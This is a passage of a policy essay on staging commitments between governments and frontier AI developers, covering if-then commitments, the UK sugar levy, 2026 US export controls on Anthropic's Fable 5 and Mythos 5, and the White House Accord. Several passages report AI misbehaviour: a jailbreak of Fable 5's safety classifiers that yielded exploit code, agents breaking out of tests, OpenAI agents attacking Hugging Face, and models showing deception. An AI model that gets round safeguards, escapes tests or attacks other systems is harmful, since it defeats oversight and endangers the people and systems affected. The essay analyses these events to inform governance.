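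Security standards can be slow and expensive to meet, since a developer may have to rebuild networks and restrict what its own researchers can copy. Officials can base these standards on existing work. Karnofsky notes that a team at RAND, a US research organisation, published guidelines for protecting models from different kinds of attacker, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both drew on them. A company that meets a demanding standard shows that it will spend heavily on something its customers never see. Better security also makes a limit on release more useful, because holding a model back achieves little if someone can steal it.

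Conditional limits on release or training come last because they can make a developer lose sales and its lead over rivals. A company might agree to hold back any model that fails a specified test until it has fixed the fault. Officials then learn whether the company will accept a result it dislikes. If the arrangement works for several releases, legislators can write a tested rule into law.

This order starts with the demands companies accept most easily, which may not be the most urgent. Security work takes so long that a developer may need to begin it while disclosure is still its only formal duty. If officials already know that a company's agents are breaking out of tests, they should address the breakouts first, even if the company would rather publish a policy.

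### Why small first steps build trust

Neither side in these negotiations can fully bind itself. Schelling, who recommended dividing large threats into smaller ones, applied the same idea to promises. In his example, two people would each give $1 million to charity if the other did the same, but whoever pays first may get nothing in return. He proposed splitting each donation into many small ones, so that neither person ever risks more than one instalment and both have a reason to continue.

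Small steps also help when one side doesn't know whether it can trust the other. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson models two partners who jointly set the stakes of their relationship, then decide separately whether to cooperate or betray each other. In the best outcomes, the stakes generally start small and grow, and partners quickly reveal whether they are trustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can build cooperation no matter how pessimistic they were at the start. A research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, gives the example of arms reduction, which countries usually carry out in phases because a country that disarmed all at once would face disaster if the other cheated.

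A company that plans to cheat might behave well until the stakes are large. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) studied this danger with pairs of strangers who played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Each player had ten tokens split between the two rounds, and could either keep a round's tokens or give the partner three times as many. In an earlier experiment with randomly chosen splits, pairs earned most when about a third of the stakes were in the first round. When players could choose the split, they moved towards a similar division and cooperated more than pairs who were randomly assigned it.

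A very small first round works less well. If nearly everything depends on the second round, even a selfish player will cooperate in the first, so cooperation doesn't help distinguish selfish players from reliable ones. A developer's willingness to publish a statement of principles is weak evidence for the same reason. Officials learn more from a first demand that a reliable company would accept but a company planning to cheat would find inconvenient, such as a strict deadline for reporting escaped agents. They shouldn't treat one third as a formula, though, because the players were anonymous, the sums were small and each game lasted only two rounds.

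### Why irreversible steps slow agreement

People who deal with each other repeatedly can usually punish a cheat by going back to their old behaviour. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) examines the case where neither side can ever reduce its cooperation. The only punishment left is to refuse the next increase. The two sides therefore can't jump straight to full cooperation, because neither would then have an increase to withhold.

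In one numerical example, full cooperation has a value of 1 and each side values the next period's payoff at 80 per cent of the current one's. The best path of cooperation the two sides can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then to about 0.56, and gradually approaches 0.8 without reaching it. As they get closer to full cooperation, another joint step gains them almost nothing, while either side can still benefit meaningfully by skipping its share. In a version of the model where the gains don't shrink, patient sides can get as close to full cooperation as they like, but sides that care too little about the future can't cooperate at all.

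Officials should leave favours that are hard to reverse until late in an agreement, or grant them in parts. If a developer withdraws testers' access, officials can withdraw a favour in response, but neither side can easily undo a corporate restructuring. California and Delaware therefore lost a lot of leverage when they approved OpenAI's restructuring all at once. Congress could, for example, override state AI laws for two years at a time and renew the override only if developers had kept their commitments.

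### A three-stage example

Suppose a developer agrees to bring 12 data centres up to a security standard in three stages. (All the figures are invented.) Each data centre costs $10 million to upgrade. After each completed stage, the government gives the developer a contract worth $50 million in profit. If the developer refuses to start or quits early, it expects stricter treatment that would cost it $10 million.

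Officials want an easy beginning, so they ask the developer to secure one data centre, then three more, then eight more. Completing the agreement would earn the developer $30 million, which is $150 million from the contracts minus $120 million of work. But it would earn $50 million by quitting after the second stage, when it has received $100 million, spent $40 million and must lose $10 million for quitting. The last stage would cost it $80 million to gain a $50 million contract and avoid that $10 million loss. The developer therefore quits, and the government ends up with four secure data centres out of twelve.

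If officials instead ask for three data centres, then four, then five, the total work and the total reward are unchanged, but the developer always gains by continuing.

| When the developer stops | Its gain under the original plan (1, 3, 8) | Its gain under the resized plan (3, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| After stage 1 | $30 million | $10 million |
| After stage 2 | $50 million | $20 million |
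| After stage 3 | $30 million | $30 million |

The margin is thin. If the cost of an upgrade rose to $13 million before the last stage, the remaining five would cost $65 million and the developer would quit again. Officials could protect against this by making the last stage even smaller and the first larger, but if they asked for eight data centres at the start, the developer would spend $80 million to earn $50 million, and would be $30 million out of pocket if the government then broke its word.

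Officials could also keep the original stages and change the contracts to $20 million, $40 million and $90 million. The developer would then have a reason to finish, if it trusted the government to award the last and largest contract, possibly after an election.

Securing four of a developer's twelve data centres may achieve nothing if thieves can steal the same model from the other eight. The agreement should therefore require the developer to keep its most capable models only in data centres it has already secured. Each stage would then provide some protection even if the developer never reached the next.

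### Steps set by date and steps set by trigger

Dates are easy to check, and companies can plan and budget for them. Italy's data protection authority used them when it set its conditions for ChatGPT's return. Dates work well for tasks that a company should do however the technology develops, but if a danger could arrive next month or in five years, an obligation with a fixed start date may begin too late or impose needless costs.

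A trigger avoids that problem by tying the obligation to the danger. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same trigger, because those who expect no danger also expect the obligation to burden them little. But someone has to decide whether the trigger has been met. A developer that runs its own tests can postpone them, choose easy ones or make little effort to find out what its model can do.

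Officials can set both a deadline for testing a model and a trigger for restricting it. A developer might have to let outsiders test each new model within 30 days of finishing its training, and restrict the model if it exceeds a threshold. The agreement should also require the restriction if the developer misses the test deadline, because otherwise the developer could avoid the restriction by never allowing the test.

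### If-then commitments

In AI policy, a promise built around a trigger is called an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, its developer must delay releasing or developing the model until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky's September 2024 paper is the standard introduction. He helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he credits another paper with the name. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.

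His main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, might be that the model gives someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance of success, say above 10 per cent. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop users from getting such help, and would have to store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't even keep the model.

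Researchers can't have people try to make a weapon with a model's help to see whether it has reached that point. They can give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests use easier questions. If a model can't answer basic questions about biology, it probably can't advise a weapon-maker. Good answers are less informative, since the model may have memorised them. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by starting the protections when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the tripwire.

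By the time he wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published policies of this type, which they have since revised, and 16 companies had said they would produce one by early 2025. The early versions differed in how much they specified in advance. OpenAI's barred releasing models above one risk level and developing them further above another. Google DeepMind's set capability levels but let the company choose the protections case by case, so outsiders couldn't know what reaching a level would require.

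Anthropic used a buffer in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model needed them. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish the thresholds they use and how they respond when a model reaches them. The US order of June 2026 also has an if-then structure, but passing the NSA's threshold has mild consequences because developers can decline to take part.

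The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause development if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause now. No company had made this promise, so none broke it. But a result that sounds alarming years ahead can seem ordinary when it arrives gradually, and a company that controls its own thresholds can adjust them to match.

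Karnofsky accepted that voluntary promises wouldn't stop companies from racing towards large profits. He suggested that early versions of these promises include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a rival that ignored such rules was close to building a more capable model. Companies may not sign without this clause, but in a close race it could apply almost permanently. He expected audits and formal standards to follow within a few years, and thought regulators might have practices mature enough to write into law after about two years, around the end of 2026.

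### The UK soft drinks levy

Britain's tax on sugary drinks provides evidence of how companies respond when a government publishes a threshold well in advance. On 16 March 2016 the government announced a levy on manufacturers and importers that would start on 6 April 2018. The rate would be 24p a litre for drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 18p for drinks with 5 to 8 grams. Drinks below 5 grams would be exempt, so companies had two years to change their recipes and avoid the charge.

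*Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) tracked drinks on supermarket websites. Before the levy was announced, 51.7 per cent of drinks in the categories it covered were above the 5-gram sugar threshold. By February 2019 the share was 15.4 per cent, which was 33.8 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend. The share among exempt drinks such as fruit juice was also 7.9 points below its trend, so the levy may not explain the whole decline.

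Many companies waited to change their drinks. Scarborough and colleagues found no effect fifty days after the announcement. The share of drinks over the threshold was 19.5 percentage points below trend fifty days before the levy began, and 30.7 points below trend fifty days after. The lead time gave companies a chance to adapt, but the approaching charge seems to have made them finish doing so. According to *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, the share of drinks below the threshold continued to rise gradually until March 2020.

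The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) reports an average sugar reduction of 47 per cent between 2015 and 2024. The levy raised £240 million in its first year instead of the £520 million officials had forecast, because so many drinks were no longer subject to it.

Many manufacturers stopped just below 5 grams. The government now plans to lower the threshold to 4.5 grams in January 2028, and producers have accused it of "moving the goalposts". The government had proposed 4 grams and an earlier date, but it gave way on both and promised no further changes during the current Parliament. Officials who expect to tighten a threshold could avoid some of this resentment by publishing the later levels at the start.

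The levy was a law, so companies couldn't escape it by refusing to sign an agreement. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* reports that, before the announcement, only Tesco and Asda had publicly said they would gradually cut the sugar in their drinks. Scarborough and colleagues contrast the levy with a voluntary campaign in Austria, which increased the number of drinks below its sugar target by 13 per cent over seven years. The countries and targets differ, and Britain was also running a voluntary sugar-reduction programme at the time, but the levy's effect was much larger and faster. The levy is good evidence for publishing thresholds backed by a charge that is certain to apply, but much weaker evidence for putting thresholds in a promise that a developer can abandon.

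Sugar is also easier to regulate than AI. It is easy to measure, and manufacturers could replace it with sweeteners. A drink that measures 4.9 grams instead of 5.1 does contain less sugar, but a developer might get a model's score under a threshold by testing it badly. Drinks companies also had two years to prepare, and a frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

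### Constraints that officials cannot divide

A developer can't take back a model's weights, the learned parameters that determine how it behaves, once they have been published or stolen. Karnofsky points out that anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Publishing them for a month, or to a tenth of the public, would have much the same effect as publishing them to everyone forever.

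Officials can still divide the steps before a model's weights are published. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers, where it can monitor users and withdraw access, then let selected researchers study the weights under strict security. It could also give the government 30 days' notice and test a copy with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. The final decision is still yes or no, but the people making it will know more about the model.

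Officials usually ask for disclosure first and limits on release later, but a developer may publish the weights of a dangerous model while they are still negotiating about incident reports. Officials should therefore ask at the first stage for one narrow promise, that the developer won't publish the weights of any model above an agreed threshold without notice and testing. The threshold needs to be high. Karnofsky stresses that open models can bring enormous benefits, and some risks that justify tighter security for a private model may not justify keeping its weights from the public. A company that plans to publish only models well below the threshold would lose almost nothing by agreeing.

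## A worked case from June 2026: export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals use two of its models. Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The department withdrew the requirement after 18 days. By then Anthropic had built a new safeguard and promised to cooperate more closely with the government.

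### The June order and its unpublished framework

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets developers give the government 30 days of access to a covered frontier model. Developers can also ask officials whether a model still in development is covered, and help choose the trusted partners who get access next. The test for coverage is classified, and Ropes & Gray warned that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will be covered.

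The disclaimer of mandatory licensing in section 3(c) applies only to "this section" of the order. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. The order therefore created no licensing system but left the Commerce Department free to require a licence under an older statute.

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said they had met the deadline, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the same companies had not seen details, presumably those of the final version, before a briefing on 4 August. Three people told Axios that the White House does not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework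 under wraps*, 2026).

Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. Nolan reported that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly want models that are close to launch-ready, and would keep them in high-security environments where even the developer's employees have limited access. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework.

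Nobody outside the process has a reliable list of participants either. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August briefing. Nolan adds Google and reports that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that month that his agency wanted "access to all the models", but he did not name the companies taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

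People who otherwise disagree have criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", which describes the events of June more accurately than the text of the order.

### From release to restored access

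Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. A report of this work reached the government.

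At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records the last successful reply at 9:58 p.m. Eastern, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

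Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. A week later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the directive.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 licence requirement, and wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, while access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

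### What each side held and gave

| | Commerce Department | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Could impose the requirement at once and lift it at will | Had a model that operators of critical infrastructure wanted for defence |
| Weaknesses | Relied on an untested legal theory | Could not separate foreign users from American ones |
| What it gave | A partial exemption after 14 days and full withdrawal after 18 | A stricter safeguard and four commitments to cooperate |

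In 1949, Acheson warned the Dutch about a penalty that Congress might impose later. Lutnick imposed his penalty first and then negotiated about removing it, so Anthropic didn't have to guess whether he was bluffing. But an effective threat also needs a clear demand, and he didn't make one. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. A company in that position has to find out what the government wants before it can agree.

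When the Pentagon issued its ultimatum in February, Anthropic had more to lose by giving in than by refusing. In June it had more to lose by refusing, because the Commerce Department had stopped it from selling its newest models to anyone. Agreeing did the company fairly little harm, because it could present the available remedy as a safety improvement.

### The new safeguard

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering when a request looks dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets past a classifier may therefore reach only something that was never very dangerous, and Anthropic maintains that this is all the Amazon researchers did.

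The company trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour. It claims that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier intervenes, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists attacks in general. A high block rate alone also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic also looks for suspicious patterns across a user's requests.

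Anthropic acknowledged that the stricter classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. To use invented numbers, if programmers sent a million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly stopped one more in every 200, it would divert another 5,000 requests a day to a weaker model. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints within days that coding had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions, although the biology refusals may have had a different cause.

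### The four commitments

Anthropic published these commitments on 30 June:

- **Early access.** Government testers get expanded access, before broad release, to models that "materially advance" capabilities relevant to national security. They can also test the safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- **Information sharing.** The company will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse, tell the government, and hand over new safeguards for testing. It will also share threat reports before publishing them and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order set up.
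- **Joint research.** Anthropic will create teams to work on shared government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for official testing and research.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

The list combines existing work with new proposals, as Anthropic pointed out. Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years. The new parts are mostly about scale, and the company attached no numbers to them. An official could not tell from the text how many days of access Anthropic must provide, how soon it must report a jailbreak, or how much computing power would be enough.

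A separate proposal might prove more useful. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. With a shared scale, a developer could know in advance which findings will lead the government to intervene. The first criterion would also have favoured Anthropic in June, since its main defence was that existing tools could do the same thing.

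### Two accounts of the danger

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If these findings are right, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers, because they could have used other models.

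The Commerce Department has given a much shorter account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said of the decision. He said it was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but he did not describe the findings. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments.

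Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two statements are compatible, because even strong safeguards can worry officials if the model behind them is dangerous enough. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, a broader bypass of Fable 5 could have given the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Anthropic's comparison shows what the Amazon researchers obtained, but it doesn't rule out that someone would have taken the method further.

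The company has at least named the models it compared, whereas the department has not described the assessment it asks the public to trust. CAISI could help by publishing its results, but on 26 June US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. The department often sends these letters to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the tool as familiar but the order's breadth as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

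The letter rested on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the Commerce Department's regulations, lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for that fear, but it found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners regardless of country.

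Anthropic may not be exporting anything at all when someone abroad types a prompt and gets a reply. Under the regulations, a company can "export" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States by releasing it to them, but a Fable 5 user sees neither the model's weights nor its code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power now.

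The department could answer by pointing to distillation, where someone sends a model enormous numbers of questions and uses the replies to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing source code from the version of a program that a computer runs. That is also possible with effort, yet the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude that version. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

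The directive worked despite that uncertainty. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June and the controls ended a week later, so the court may never decide the question. An official can get a lot from a legally doubtful power if the company would lose more during a lawsuit than by settling. But a later target with more time or less to lose might take a case to judgment and win.

### Speed and predictability

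Anthropic complained on 12 June that the intervention lacked a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", though it did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Members of Congress raised the same point at Kessler's hearing. Representative Pramila Jayapal worried about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reported that by August Senate Democrats were calling the administration's approach to AI "unpredictable".

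Kessler answered that the law did not require more. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. He also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

The practical argument for skipping those reviews is speed. Fable 5 was already on sale around the world, and officials believed they had seen its safeguards fail. A published rule could have taken months, and if the officials were right about the danger, each day of consultation would have given attackers more time with the model.

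This justifies acting on the Friday evening much better than what followed. Once the models were offline, the emergency was over, and officials could have given Anthropic a written account of the problem and the standard for fixing it. Acting quickly also hurt security, because the order cut off partners who were using Mythos 5 to repair their own systems, and they waited two weeks for the exemption. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* called export controls a "blunt tool" for this purpose.

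### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the Mythos 5 controls, another developer announced a restricted launch. Mayer Brown does not name the company, but the details match OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The developer had shown the government what its models could do. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out "a repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July.

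*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the preview as "government-mandated", whereas the announcement called the restricted launch a response to a request. Formally it was a request, since the June order didn't require anyone to take part. But it was harder to refuse because the same government had taken a competitor's product off the market two weeks earlier.

The earlier formula gives a sense of how much the Anthropic case might have mattered. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer thinks a forced suspension would cost it $300 million. If it puts the chance of suspension at 1%, it will accept a delay costing up to $3 million to avoid it. If watching a rival's suspension raises its estimate to 20%, it will accept a delay costing up to $60 million. In July, Kessler attached a background threat to the voluntary scheme when he told the committee that companies now know BIS has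 "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order.

But OpenAI had been moving in this direction before the controls. On 5 June, it said federal agencies could assess its frontier models before release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had agreements with five developers, including OpenAI.

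So the Anthropic case probably did little to persuade OpenAI to show the government its models. But it may well have made OpenAI more willing to withhold them from most customers at the government's request, which goes beyond what the company had offered on 5 June. The timing fits, but OpenAI could also have wanted a cautious launch for its own reasons, or a good relationship with the officials writing the framework. Google disclosed on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. This is even weaker evidence of the case's influence, because Google DeepMind was one of the five developers with an agreement.

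### Applying the four tests

One clear change in Anthropic's behaviour is that Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier. The company fixes jailbreaks anyway, so it might have built something similar without an order, though perhaps more slowly and with less disruption to ordinary users. The effect of the four commitments is much harder to estimate, because much of what they describe was already happening and Anthropic has not said which parts are new.

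Outsiders can check very little. Users can see when the classifier diverts a request, but they can't check the 99% figure without the Amazon report. Government testers can check it, and they know whether they are getting the access Anthropic promised, but the public learns their conclusions mainly from Anthropic. In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the institute's Aya Ibrahim made a similar objection to the August framework, that the public can't judge the quality of benchmarks it has never seen.

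It is still unknown whether the commitments will last. Anthropic made them while the government controlled its two newest models, and the government gave up that control the same day. Since then, some of the pressure has been in the opposite direction, from customers who want fewer wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic has promised to reduce these errors, but observers would need test results from before and after any change to know whether the classifier had become more accurate or just more lenient. A harder test would be government testers asking for more time when Anthropic had a finished model and a rival had just released a better one.

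The June case may not have caused the steps that followed. Trump had ordered the framework before Anthropic released either model. By the time of the White House Accord in September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave officials a separate and more public reason to act. In June, Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. Congress had not passed any by early December, so the Commerce Department could still deal with the next dangerous model by sending its developer a private letter.

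## Writing the terms of an agreement: the White House Accord and the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June 2026 are hard to enforce because they contained no dates or quantities. Two broader agreements show how much wording matters. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 fits on one page and has no penalties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is far longer, and companies that ignore it still have to obey the AI Act.

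### What six companies signed

President Trump signed the Accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, although both of their companies build AI models.

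The White House Accord begins with the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This statement does not commit them to anything, but they make promises in the four "layers of controls and audits" that follow.

The first layer is internal controls. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. According to the clause quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the controls are also meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording allows two readings, and nobody has the authority to choose between them. If a company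 is promising results, it breaks its promise whenever one of its models gets into somebody else's system. If it is only promising to have controls, it can claim to have kept its word even after its model hacks a hospital.

The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Some signatories already had something similar. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, described an officer responsible for Anthropic's safety policy and an OpenAI advisory group that recommends safeguards to the company's leaders. The Accord uses the verb "empower", which could mean letting the team stop a release or only letting it write to someone who can.

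In the third layer, an independent "external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work. An auditor usually examines a company's procedures, while an evaluator tests its models. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. One company could give specialists three months with an unreleased model, another could pay an accounting firm to read its policies for a week, and both could claim to comply.

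The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company addresses their findings. The Accord doesn't commit companies to sharing those findings with the government or the public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee probably already qualifies as such a committee.

Banks use a similar structure, in which separate people run the controls, check them and report to the board. But a bank's auditors apply published accounting standards, and public bodies inspect the auditors. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to write their own standards. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

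### No penalties, and a law "over time"

Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", which in practice means that a company risks embarrassment if it breaks a promise. It may also face some legal risk, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would be an obvious target, but a claim to have "robust" controls is much harder to prove false. The vague wording therefore makes the promises harder to enforce under the one general law that might have covered them.

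The signatories also said that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the four steps into law. They named no date or event, such as a missed audit, that would lead them to support a bill. A company could quote this statement both to support the FRONTIER Act, the federal frontier safety bill, and to ask Congress to wait. The signatories added that they are committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them. That is the Accord's firmest sentence, but it has the same undefined terms as the four layers.

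WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that companies were already taking or had already promised some of these steps. Alex Pascal, head of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Former FTC chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The chemical industry's early record with Responsible Care supports her view. But the White House was not offering to regulate in September 2026, so the immediate alternative to a weak agreement may have been no agreement.

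### The dates added on 3 December

The four layers initially had no deadlines. Officials met the signatories 65 days later and set some. CNA lists SpaceX among the companies at the meeting because xAI is now part of SpaceX. The White House statement used different verbs for different items.

| Item | Wording | Date | What would show that a company had done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | "agreed" to form | 31 December 2026 | The team's names and written powers |
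| External auditor | "agreed" to hire | 31 December 2026 | A signed contract |
| Plan for technical controls | "agreed" to announce | 31 December 2026 | A published plan |
| Minimum internal standards | "committed" to have in place | 31 January 2027 | The standards themselves |
| Board committee meeting to review compliance | "will aim" to meet | 31 January 2027 | Minutes of the meeting |

The first four are promises, but the last is an aim, so a company whose committee first meets in March can truthfully say that it aimed for January. The distinction is odd because arranging a board meeting is much easier than monitoring an AI model, and officials could reasonably have asked for a firm date.

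The firm promises also require less than they seem to. A company can hire an auditor by 31 December without letting that auditor examine anything until summer. The third item commits the companies only to announcing a plan. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House as calling this plan "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls". The controls had no common deadline, and each company could choose its own in its timeline.

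The sequence is also a problem, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. An auditor hired early could help improve those standards, but would then be judging a system it had helped design.

Even so, the dates improved the Accord. Before the meeting, nobody could have shown that a company was late. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask the six companies to name their auditors, and a refusal will suggest that the company is late.

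### The Super Intelligence Force

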